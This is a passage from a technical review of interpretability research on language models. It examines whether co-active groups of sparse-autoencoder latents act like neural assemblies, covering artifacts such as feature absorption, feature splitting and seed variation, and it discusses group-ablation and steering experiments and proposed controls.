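A group from the first layer of GPT-2 Small has a different structure, with one latent for each day of the week and an eighth that connects them. The eighth marks tokens that lack a leading space, although it looks like a second Tuesday latent when examined alone. "Friday" without a leading space therefore activates both the Friday latent and the eighth. Each of the seven day latents is active only on its own day, whereas the latents in an assembly bound by excitation would be expected to turn on and off together. The Monday and Friday latents are in the same group because both have an edge to the eighth. A clustering method that follows chains of edges can group latents that are never active together.

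The five latents in a third group seem to act as alternatives to one another. They respond to different uses of the word "how", such as degree ("just how difficult this issue is") and condition ("How are you?"). Clear cases mostly activate the latents for one use, while ambiguous cases split the activity among several. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this kind of coactivation could measure the model's uncertainty.

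Rival latents can still be active together more often than chance predicts, because they respond to the same word. Suppose "how" accounts for 1,000 of a million tokens, and two rival latents are each active on 500 of those tokens and nowhere else, with both active on 100. Over the whole text, chance predicts 0.25 joint activations, so the observed 100 is 400 times the chance level. Among the "how" tokens alone, chance predicts 250, so 100 is less than half the chance level. Counting joint activations on single tokens therefore removes the effect of a shared document but not that of a shared word.

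The direction of a latent also does not always predict which other latents are active with it on a single token. Clarke and colleagues found a group of latents for the number words "two" to "ten", then trained a simple classifier to find the direction for number words in general in Gemma-2-2b's activations. The latent closest to that direction responds most strongly to "one", but it was not in the group because it is rarely active with the others. The match between directions and lobes in *The Geometry of Concepts* is an average over thousands of latents, so individual latents can be exceptions.

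Clarke and colleagues found that in wider dictionaries, fewer pairs of latents were active together more often than expected, and the groups were fewer and smaller. They think this is because wider dictionaries have more specific latents, which can be active more independently. But part of the trend in group size may come from the method, because its limit of 200 latents is 26 per cent of the smallest dictionary and only 0.4 per cent of the largest. Chance overlap is also hard to measure for latents that are rarely active. In the widest dictionaries, about 30 latents are active per token, so two average latents in the dictionary of 49,152 should coincide by chance less than once in two million tokens, and a single coincidence in a sample of that size is above chance.

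The number of latents that an SAE activates per token also affects these groups. The "of" group came from a dictionary with an average of about 80 active latents. Clarke and colleagues found a similar group of five latents in a sparser dictionary for the same layer, with an average of 22, but this group separated the quantities more sharply and seemed to mix latents less. This difference raises the question of whether such groups belong to the model or to the SAE, which the next section discusses.

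Some research on groups of latents or on co-occurrence doesn't measure whether latents are active together. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) describes compact groups of latents that can be used to identify a token's part of speech. The researchers selected the latents by their relation to part-of-speech labels, so two latents for different kinds of noun could both belong to the noun group without ever being active together. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) represents each latent in a GPT-2 Small dictionary as a graph of the words that appear near its strong activations. Clustering these graphs groups latents that respond to similar kinds of text, such as code or heavy punctuation, whether or not they are active at the same time.

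### Recurring states of a whole layer

Instead of pairing units, one can look for patterns that recur across a whole layer. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, call such patterns chunks, after the psychological term for a set of items that people remember as one. A chunk consists of a set of units $C$, a typical value for each, and a limit $\Delta$ on how far the activity may depart from those values. If $h_C$ is the activity of the set, $\bar h_C$ its typical activity and $d$ the number of units in the layer, the chunk is present when

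$$\frac{\lVert h_C-\bar h_C\rVert^2}{d}\le\Delta$$

Wu and colleagues studied units in LLaMA-3-8B that are entries of the residual stream, which they call neurons. To find the chunk for a word such as "cheese", they recorded the state of a layer each time the word occurred and averaged the recordings. A unit was included in the chunk if its value stayed close to its average at every occurrence. They tried 40 levels of strictness for how close the value had to stay, and kept the one that best distinguished "cheese" from other words.

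A unit therefore belongs to a chunk if its value is consistent, whether or not it is active. Suppose one unit has the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on three occurrences of "cheese", a second has 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and a third has 0.2, 1.5 and 3. With a tolerance of 0.2, the first two are members and the third is not, even though the second is practically inactive and the third is active every time. A chunk can include units that are reliably off, which a coactivation group leaves out.

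The chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" identified their words in every layer, with few false alarms. They did so better than individual SAE latents, although a chunk has the advantage that it can draw on thousands of units at once. Wu and colleagues also found chunks for the 100 most common English words in several other models, including two that are not transformers. In another test, they looked for a pattern shared by stories in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. The pattern appeared at the ends of sentences in new stories with this plot but not in stories without it.

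Wu and colleagues compared the activity patterns in small recurrent networks with a known structure in the data. They trained a network to predict the next letter in sequences built from the "words" CDAB, AB and ABCD, separated by runs of E. CD is followed by AB in the first word and by E after the last, so the network has to tell the two cases apart. The trained network showed more distinct patterns of activity than an untrained one, about as many as there were words in the sequence. Its patterns therefore seem to depend on context and not just on the current letter.

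Their method for finding chunks without labels uses no subset of units. It learns a dictionary of 2,000 patterns for each layer, each as long as the layer's whole state, and adjusts them so that every state is close to at least one. With $X_m$ for the state at token $m$, $M$ for the number of tokens and $D_k$ for pattern $k$, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\max_{k}\,\cos(D_k, X_m)$$

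where the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Wu and colleagues applied this to LLaMA-3-8B as it processed sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma*. In the early layers, different commas activated similar patterns, as did different adjectives, and in later layers the patterns diverged. This method sorts tokens into 2,000 kinds. It does not sort units into groups, since each pattern involves every unit in the layer. The patterns therefore show that whole states recur, but not which units are responsible.

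### How much of a network is grouped?

The published figures for how many units belong to groups, and how large the groups are, depend heavily on the researchers' settings.

| Units | Window | Share in a group | Size of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons in T5 | One input to the layer | All, by design | 32, by design |
| 16,000 latents in Gemma-2-2b (lobes) | 256 tokens | All, by design | Thousands |
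| Latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b | One token | A small fraction, lower in wider dictionaries | At most 200, by design; 5 to 8 in the best-studied examples |
| 65,000 latents in Llama-3.1-8B | Whole sample | At least 5 per cent | At least 4, by design; about 80 on average at most |

The figures in the last row are calculated from the number of groups. The 814 groups have at least four latents each, so together they contain at least 3,256 of the 65,000 latents, or 5 per cent. If they contained all 65,000, they would average about 80 latents each. The examples in the third row are small partly because Clarke and colleagues searched the Gemma-2-2b dictionaries for interpretable groups of five to seven latents.

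Only the methods in the last two rows can leave a unit ungrouped, so only they can show how common groups are. These methods differ in window, measure and clustering algorithm, and a latent that is isolated in token-level counts may well belong to a group in sample-level counts. The token-level study is more relevant to simultaneous activity, and it found that most latents belong to no group.

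## Do the groups belong to the model, or to the data and the tool?

The model, the data and the tool can each produce these groups. Recurring topics in text make unconnected units activate together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split one feature across many latents, merge several features into one latent, or produce different latents when retrained. Some of the structure also appears without an SAE, so the tool can't explain all of it. But coactivation counts alone don't show which of the three produced a group.

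### Patterns in the text

A fixed format can make unconnected latents active together, like the shared topic in the China example. HTML, the code of web pages, opens a tag, names it, sets its attributes and later closes it, so latents for these four steps would look like a tight group if we count co-activation by block.

This sequence turned up in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, when Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for structure without an SAE. They sampled many slightly different versions of the model's weights and recorded how the behaviour of each attention head varied with the model's error on one token. For head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the text $x$, they call the result a susceptibility:

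$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\phi_C$ is a measure of the head's behaviour, $\ell_{xy}$ is the error on that token, and $L$ is the average error over all text. Each token in its context gets one of these numbers per head. Gordon and colleagues clustered 780,000 tokens by these numbers and found 510 clusters. One cluster contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, so the clusters reflect more than the token's identity.

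They then compared the clusters with SAE latents. A cluster counted as matched if some latent was unusually active on its tokens and had low activity on the tokens of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51 per cent) had a match. The latents came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, so some clusters may lack a match only because the two models differ. A match between two different methods is good evidence that the pattern is not an artifact of the SAE, but it is not evidence of a group of units, because these clusters are sets of tokens.

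The theory behind the method helps to separate the contributions of the text and the model. Gordon and colleagues show that

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ run over recurring patterns in the text, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average zero. The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how far a pair of patterns accounts for $y$ following $x$, and it depends only on the text. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair. A cluster forms when its tokens share a strong pattern and the model responds strongly to it. The same clusters also hold together in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but all of these models learned from the same collection of text.

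To estimate how much of a coactivation group comes from the text alone, one can repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, which has learned nothing. One might expect the groups to vanish, but they need not. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, $x=\sum_i f_i d_i$, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $R$. Then

$$Rx=\sum_i f_i\,(R\,d_i)$$

The features have new directions but are present in the same amounts on the same inputs. With enough dimensions, directions that were nearly perpendicular stay nearly perpendicular, so an SAE trained on $Rx$ could find the same features with the same coactivation. Real layers are not this simple, but even an untrained transformer starts from a different vector for each word and mixes in vectors from earlier words, which carry information about the topic. A group that is just as strong in the random copy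 therefore does not depend on what the model learned. This problem affects susceptibilities less. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small model's responses to particular patterns were weak at the start of training and then grew quickly.

### One feature divided among many latents

In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Splitting can be harmless. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", which together still cover the letter.

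The problem is worse when a feature has more than one dimension. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, and a ring needs at least two dimensions. An SAE latent has only one direction, so it can represent one part of the ring but not the whole. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many directions an SAE then needs. If the feature has $d$ dimensions and size $t$, the SAE can use at most $k$ latents for it at once, and the error must stay below $\varepsilon$, the number of directions is at least

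$$N\ \ge\ C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}\qquad (k<d)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The result assumes that the model uses a continuous range of values and not just a few points.

For a full circle with one latent active at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number of directions needed. Ordinary latents can't have negative activity, so they must be spaced around the whole circle. Keeping the error below 10 per cent of the radius takes 32 latents, and below 5 per cent takes 63. In three dimensions, halving the error would quadruple the number.

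If enough latents can be active at once, a few directions can reproduce the feature exactly, but adding more still reduces the usual sparsity penalty, which is proportional to total activity. A point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular directions, needs 0.71 of each, or 1.41 in total. A latent that points straight at it needs only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such directions lowers the training loss. Their proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active instead of using this penalty. In their simulations, however, halving the number of latents a TopK SAE could activate at once from 64 to 32 raised the number it used for a 16-dimensional feature from about 32 to 647.

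Pieces of one feature can look like an assembly. Neighbours among the 32 latents are 11 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.98, enough overlap to be mistaken for recruitment. Latents on opposite sides of the ring would not be active on the same token, but they would be in the same document if it mentions several months. Counting co-activation by document could therefore produce a "months group" from a single feature.

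Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE that switches whole sets of directions on or off together. In an ordinary SAE for Mistral-7B, 12 latents made the dominant contributions to the representation of months, compared with two sets in the new SAE. For GPT-2, they tested ten families of words, such as weekdays and colours, and tried to predict which member of a family was present. One set of six directions predicted this with 86.2 per cent accuracy, against 68.9 per cent for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. The new SAE reconstructed the model's activations slightly less well. It may also combine features that are separate in the model, since one of its sets in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons.

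### Features that the sparsity penalty merges

An SAE can also hide coactivation. Chanin and colleagues show this in a toy model with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One feature is present in 25 per cent of inputs, and each of the others in 5 per cent. When all four occur independently, the SAE learns one latent for each. They then make one of the rarer features a child of the most common one, so that it occurs only when its parent does, just as every instance of "short" is also a word that starts with S.

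The table compares two ways of representing the parent and child. It assumes that every feature has strength 1 and every latent's direction has length 1.

| Input | Share of inputs | One latent per feature | What the SAE learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | Both latents off | Both latents off |
| Parent only | 20% | Parent latent at 1 | Parent latent at 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | Both latents at 1 (total 2) | Child latent at 1.41, parent latent off |

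Both solutions rebuild every input exactly. In the second, the child latent points along the sum of the two features, so it can represent both by itself. The average total activity falls from 0.30 to 0.27, so this solution has a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The parent latent still looks like a detector for the parent, but it stays inactive whenever the child is present.

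The two true features are positively correlated (phi coefficient = 0.40), but the two latents are never active together (phi = −0.11). An analyst who trusted the latents would therefore conclude that the features exclude each other. When latents are never active together, this could suggest inhibition between rival groups, but absorption can also cause it.

The same thing happens in language models. One SAE for Gemma-2-2b has a latent that is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a second latent for that word is active instead. The second latent's direction is about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but the second latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount to that direction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the second latent, the model lost much of its preference for S as the first letter. Ablating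 it no longer had this effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. Dalili and Mahdavi used the same first-letter task in GPT-2 and measured full absorption rates of 21.4 per cent for the best ordinary SAE and 8.7 per cent for their own.

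Theory also suggests that features that often occur together are hard to recover. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that an SAE training method can recover all the true features under certain conditions. One condition limits how often any two features occur together:

$$\rho_2=\max_{i\ne j}\frac{\text{number of inputs with both } i \text{ and } j}{\text{number of inputs with } i}\ \ll\ \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

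where $n$ is the number of features. They simulated 256 features, for which the limit is 6.25 per cent, and the share of features recovered fell sharply as the overlap approached it. With 16,000 features, the limit would be 0.8 per cent. Two features that are each present on 100 tokens and share 40 of them exceed this about fifty times over.

The members of an assembly should be active together most of the time, which would exceed the theorem's limit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an SAE will recover them. An SAE may still succeed, because the theorem only gives conditions under which recovery is certain.

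### Different dictionaries for the same model

Changing the size of the dictionary can create or remove a group. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with one. If most squares in the data are blue, the blue and square latents form a coactivation group in the small SAE, but the larger SAE has no such group because no two of its latents are ever active together. This could partly explain why Clarke and colleagues found fewer and smaller groups in wider dictionaries.

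The researchers tested for such combinations by training a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers also moved latents between GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes. Some latents from a larger SAE improved the smaller one's reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Others overlapped with latents already in the smaller SAE, and helped only when they replaced those latents.

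Training the same kind of SAE again from a different random seed also changes the latents. Measuring the change is difficult because two latents can be alike in one way and not in another. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that latents in two SAEs can have identical directions and never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and identical activity, even if both SAEs reconstruct the model perfectly. For activity, they use the similarity

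$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h_j^2]\,\mathbb E[h_k^2]}}$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the activities of the two latents. If a latent in one SAE corresponds to four equal parts in another, all with its direction, the similarity of direction is 1 but each part has an activity similarity of only 0.5.

Suvorikova and colleagues therefore allow each latent's weight, which is its mean squared activity, to be split among several latents in the other SAE. They choose the division with the least total mismatch. In one pair of SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, both had a latent for words such as "mom", "dad" and "my", but the two latents overlapped only partly. The method assigned 98.75 per cent of one latent's weight to the other, but this made up only 55 per cent of the other's weight.

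A repeat of the comparison covered three larger models, including GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. The most active latents held half of the total weight but accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent of the mismatch between seeds, while the least active held a tenth of the weight and accounted for 28 to 40 per cent. Groups made of weak or rare latents are therefore the least likely to reappear with a different seed.

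These figures describe how the mismatch is distributed, not what percentage of latents two SAEs share. Agreement between SAEs also depends on the training method. Chen and colleagues compared SAEs for Qwen2.5-1.5B across seeds and found that the latents of TopK SAEs agreed least in direction.

### Does a latent survive a change of context?

If latents were independent labels for properties, the latents for "yellow shovel" should include those for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this prediction in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, first by training SAEs on artificial data with known features. When two features were present together, SAEs that were wide enough activated nearly the same latents as they did for the two features separately. TopK SAEs can't pass this test in general, because adding one active latent means dropping another.

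For language models, Bolik and colleagues used 200 nouns, each with up to five adjectives in front of it, in the sentence "This is a … ." They recorded the active latents on the noun each time. If $F_0$ is the set for the noun alone and $F_k$ the set after $k$ adjectives, the share of latents lost is

$$\mathcal R=\frac{|F_0\setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

The loss was typically between 20 and 60 per cent, and it grew with the number of adjectives. The general pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and in several types of SAE.

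Such losses would make a group hard to recognise in a new context. If each of five latents had an independent 40 per cent chance of dropping out, all five would remain active only 8 per cent of the time. A group found on plain nouns could then seem to be missing from longer phrases even if the model still represented the object.

Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it lost latents in much the same way. Bolik and colleagues also think that overlap between directions is too small an effect to explain the losses. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Most of these had faded to near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative readings. So part of the information was present earlier, but the SAE covers only one layer at a time.

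Some losses may be correct. The noun directly follows "a" in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel", so a latent for words that directly follow an article should switch off. This can't explain why the losses keep growing after the first adjective, but it means the percentage overstates how much information about the shovel the model loses.

### Correlated inputs do not rule out an assembly

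An assembly in the brain would also reflect the statistics of its input. Hebb's dog assembly forms only because dogs keep activating the same neurons, and in the simulation by Ecker and colleagues, shared input best predicted which neurons belonged to an assembly. Correlated input therefore can't rule out an assembly in a trained network, because it would rule out assemblies in brains too.

Correlations in the text can explain how a group of units arose, but they don't settle whether the units now affect one another, so they aren't evidence against an assembly. Coactivation isn't evidence for one either, because correlated text would make the units active together whether or not they were linked.

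Telling the two cases apart requires breaking the correlation. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues did this by stimulating neurons while there were no stripes on the screen. The corresponding test in a language model is to change some members of the group while keeping the text the same.

### Minimum controls for a claimed group

Before running that test, researchers should check that they have a group worth testing. The following controls address the problems above.

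1. Compare the group's coactivation with chance within the same topic, type of document and word. For rare latents, use enough text that chance predicts at least several joint activations.
2. Compare the members' directions. If they lie close together or in a space of only a few dimensions, treat them as possible pieces of one feature.
3. For each property that a latent seems to track, train a simple classifier on the model's activations. Then inspect the inputs where the classifier finds the property but the latent is silent, and check whether a narrower latent has absorbed it.
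4. Train the SAE again with several seeds and at least two widths and levels of sparsity. Match latents by both direction and activity, allow one latent to match several, and check whether the matched latents form a group again.
5. Repeat the whole procedure, including the SAE training, on a copy of the model with random weights. Also compare the group with random sets of latents that are active equally often.
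6. Look for the same structure without an SAE, for example with classifiers or susceptibilities, and preferably in the same model.
7. Choose the group's members on one set of texts and measure their coactivation on others, including texts that describe the same thing in more detail.

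## Do the groups work as units, and are they reused?

Groups of latents can jointly change a language model's answers, and the same group can do so for different questions. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They found groups of latents that activate together, then intervened on them. However, in the one task where they compared a single latent with a group, the single latent produced most of the effect. Some groups may also be one feature counted once at every layer.

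### How Deng and colleagues found the groups

Each prompt given to Gemma 2 2B combined a concept with a relation. For example, "The capital city of China is" combined the concept China with the relation "capital city", and followed three completed examples about other countries. The prompts covered ten countries with three relations (capital, currency and language), eleven English words with three target languages for translation, and eight verbs with five changes (synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form and first letter).

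Each layer had its own SAE with about 16,000 latents. Deng and colleagues built the groups for a prompt in four steps.

1. At each layer, they kept every latent that was among the five most active on at least one token.
2. They linked two latents in adjacent layers if their activity had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens.
3. They dropped latents that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large collection of text, because such latents respond to too many things.
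4. They treated each set of latents that were still linked, directly or through other latents, as one group.

A prompt has only about 30 tokens, and a rare latent may be active on just one of them. If two latents are each active only on the token "China", their correlation is exactly 1, even if they respond to different things in other texts. If one of them is also active at half strength on a second token, the correlation falls to 0.89 and they are no longer linked. A group is therefore a set of latents that are active in the same places in one short text. To make the groups less dependent on a single prompt, Deng and colleagues kept only the latents that appeared in a country's group for all three relations, and did the same for relations and for the translation task. For verbs, steering worked best with the groups from individual prompts.

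They chose groups by looking at what happened when they ablated each one, because they could not rely on the published labels of the latents. In the groups from prompts about Spain, no label mentioned Spain, and some groups for target languages had labels about programming. For countries, they picked the groups whose removal changed the answer in the most orderly way, and for words and verbs they merged several groups that seemed relevant. This selection by hand favours groups with a clear effect.

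### Removing a group and putting another in its place

To ablate a group, Deng and colleagues set all its latents to zero and compared the model's predictions for the next token with those of a normal run. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ in the normal run and $q(y)$ its probability after the ablation. It is zero if the predictions are identical. For most prompts, two or three groups had a much larger effect than the others.

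The effects differed in line with what each group seemed to represent. Asked for the capital of China, the model normally gives "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. Without the China group, its top answers were Madrid (39 per cent), Warsaw and Rome, so it still named a capital, but the wrong one. Without the "capital city" group, its top answers were "the" (12 per cent), "China" and "Beijing".

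To steer the model, they ablated one group and amplified another. To swap China for Nigeria, for example, they ablated the China group and raised the activity of each member of the Nigeria group by a fixed fraction of that member's highest recorded activity. The swap succeeded if the model then answered a question about China with the correct answer for Nigeria. They also swapped relations, such as "capital city" for "language", and swapped a country and a relation at once. The steering prompts were worded differently from those used to find the groups and contained no examples. The table gives the average success rates.

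| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts in the larger Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 93, 97 and 92 per cent.

These rates are somewhat inflated, because Deng and colleagues tried up to twenty strengths of amplification and reported the one that scored best on the same tests. The choice of strength matters most for concepts. Swapping countries succeeded 96 per cent of the time at a strength of 0.10, 54 per cent at 0.20 and 22 per cent at 0.25. Swapping relations was less sensitive to strength, and for country facts it succeeded at least 60 per cent of the time at every strength from 0.10 to 1. Some swaps also need no steering to succeed, because both countries have the same expected answer. Nigeria, Britain and the United States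 share English, and France, Germany and Spain share the euro. This affects 12 of the 270 country swaps, too few to change the result much.

In the verb task, swapping in the relations "synonym", "antonym" and "past tense" never worked, while swapping in "first letter" worked 81 per cent of the time. Swaps seem to work when the relation's answers come from a limited class of tokens, such as city names, German words or single letters. A group can then raise the probability of the whole class while the concept selects one member of it. The past tense has no such class, because each verb has its own past-tense form. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads handle the relations that failed.

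Another failure suggests that the groups are incomplete. When the researchers ablated the group for "fish" and amplified the one for "here", the model answered with the word for "sea" in both Spanish and German. Something related to water was evidently still active outside the ablated group.

### Does the group do more than its best member?

Deng and colleagues repeated the country test with single latents. For each country and relation, they took the latent whose ablation had the largest effect and steered with it alone. Steering succeeded in 83 per cent of cases for concepts, 83 per cent for relations and 75 per cent for both, compared with 96, 93 and 90 per cent for the full groups. They conclude that a concept is spread over a population of latents.

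The difference is real but modest. One latent alone achieves most of the group's effect, whereas in the taxi example removing any one latent hardly mattered and removing all three did. The comparison also changes two things at once, because a group has more latents and covers more layers. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used the same model and the same collection of SAEs to match latents across layers by the similarity of their directions. Intervening on the matched latents at many layers steered the model better than intervening at one. Because the matched latents have similar directions, repeating nearly the same intervention at several layers may be enough to explain the advantage of a group.

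A fairer comparison would push activations along the best latent's direction at every layer the group covers, and use random sets of equally active latents as a control.

The groups for countries and words are fairly specific. Deng and colleagues ablated groups from one task and measured the model's accuracy on all three, leaving out questions that the ablation was meant to disrupt. Without ablation, accuracy was 100 per cent on every task.

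| Ablated groups | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

During these tests, Deng and colleagues replaced the model's activations at each layer with the SAEs' reconstructions, so the scores of 100 per cent also show that the replacement did little harm by itself. Ablating the groups for verbs, however, damaged every task, so these groups probably include latents that the model needs to answer questions in general.

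### Reuse without recruitment

The study gives good evidence of reuse within its three tasks. The main China groups from the capital and currency prompts were identical, and the "language" groups from prompts about China and Nigeria differed by only a few links. In the translation task, amplifying the group for "red" produced *rojo*, *rouge* or *rot*, depending on the prompt's target language. The group therefore represents a meaning that the model can express in several languages.

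The range of contexts is narrow, though. Every prompt for China contained the word "China", so the group may depend on that word. Further tests could use prompts such as "The currency of the country where the Great Wall stands is", and ordinary prose instead of quiz questions.

Deng and colleagues did not test recruitment, because they set the activity of every member of a group themselves. This is more like shining light on every neuron in an engram, so the success of the Nigeria group doesn't show that any member would have activated the others. The results would look the same if the members had no influence on one another and each raised the probability of "Abuja" separately. A test of recruitment would amplify only some members and record the rest, as researchers did in mice when they stimulated two neurons and watched the others.

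### One feature at many layers

A more basic objection to treating these groups as assemblies is that the latents in a group may all represent a single feature. If the first layer writes a China direction at the token "China", the residual stream can carry it through every later layer, and each layer's SAE may have learned a latent for it. These latents would be active together because they detect the same direction, and Deng and colleagues' method would link them into a chain of up to 26 latents, one per layer.

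Some properties of the groups fit this description. The method links only latents in adjacent layers. Eight of the ten country groups begin in the first layer, and the China group extends through nearly every layer.

Such chains exist in other models. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small over 10 million tokens. In one chain, latents in the first several layers respond to the word "panic" or to related ideas, and each has a correlation of at least 0.96 with the next. When they searched the whole network for groups, many of the simpler ones were chains like this. However, more than half of the latents at each layer had no counterpart in the next or previous layer with a correlation of at least 0.95, and in late layers this rose to about 80 per cent.

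Laptev and colleagues found more continuity in late layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each active latent, they found the latent with the most similar direction in the previous layer's stream, in the attention output and in the MLP output, then checked which of these were active. After layer 18, fewer latents had an active match only in the MLP output, and more had one only in the previous layer. This test is much looser than requiring a correlation of 0.95 over millions of tokens, which may explain part of the difference from GPT-2. The continuity matters for Deng and colleagues' relation groups because most of the groups for countries and languages lie in the last quarter to half of the same model.

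Laptev and colleagues also removed a latent's predecessor from the stream to see whether the latent switched off. Removing the predecessor with the most similar direction worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar. This result is consistent with recruitment, in which one latent activates the next, but it would also occur if both latents read the same vector, since deleting it at one layer deletes it at the next. Latents with several active predecessors, such as one in the previous layer and one in the MLP output, are more interesting. Removing just one of these predecessors lowered the latent's activity less, so another source was helping to maintain it.

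A third study seems at first to contradict the objection. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on all the layers of a model at once, mainly with Pythia models. If features passed through unchanged, a latent should switch on at one layer and stay on at the later ones. But for a given prompt, most latents were active at only one layer, and the same latent could be active at different layers for different tokens. The spread of a latent's activity over the layers for one token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the spread over all tokens.

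This counts against exact copies, but a feature can persist while its direction changes. If the direction turned by 15 degrees at each layer, neighbouring layers would have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and after six layers the direction could be perpendicular to the original. A single SAE would need several latents to represent it across those layers. Lawson and colleagues identify such drift as an obstacle. They tried to correct for it by translating each layer's activations into the terms of the last layer, but this made latents for a single token only modestly more persistent. Their SAE also allows only 32 active latents at a time, so it would miss a feature that is present but weak.

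Balcells and colleagues found that some latents behave like logical gates on latents in the layer below, rather than copies of them. A latent for Estonia, for example, is active almost only when two latents in the layer below are both active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names that include Estonian ones. The Estonia latent has a narrower meaning than either of them. This is evidence of a computation, but the evidence is correlational, and the link runs only from lower layers to higher ones, as in a circuit.

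Deng and colleagues also tried transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. This bears on the objection because a feature that persists in the residual stream doesn't need a transcoder latent to rewrite it at every layer, so copies should be a smaller problem. Swapping one target language for another worked only 27 per cent of the time with transcoders, compared with 98 per cent with SAEs.

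We can't attribute the whole drop to copying, because the transcoders also missed relevant information. For some prompts, the researchers could ablate nearly all of the most active latents without changing the answer. They found groups with a causal effect for only seven of the eleven words. They also had to lower the correlation threshold to 0.7, which produced very large, overlapping groups. The result shows that the high success rates depend on the tool, but it doesn't show why.

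A crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once, allows a more direct check. Barez and colleagues explain that each latent has a separate direction for each layer, so one latent can represent a feature that persists or changes through the stream. If the China group shrinks to a single crosscoder latent, it was one feature. If several latents with different meanings remain, they form a group whose members could be tested for recruitment.

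### Attribution graphs and their hand-made groups

Other researchers look for structure by tracing how one latent contributes to another, without relying on correlations. The method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a transcoder that spans several layers, then draws an attribution graph of the computation on one prompt. The nodes are active latents, and an edge shows how much one contributes to another or to the answer.

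Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In their best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. This takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the graph has features for Texas in between.

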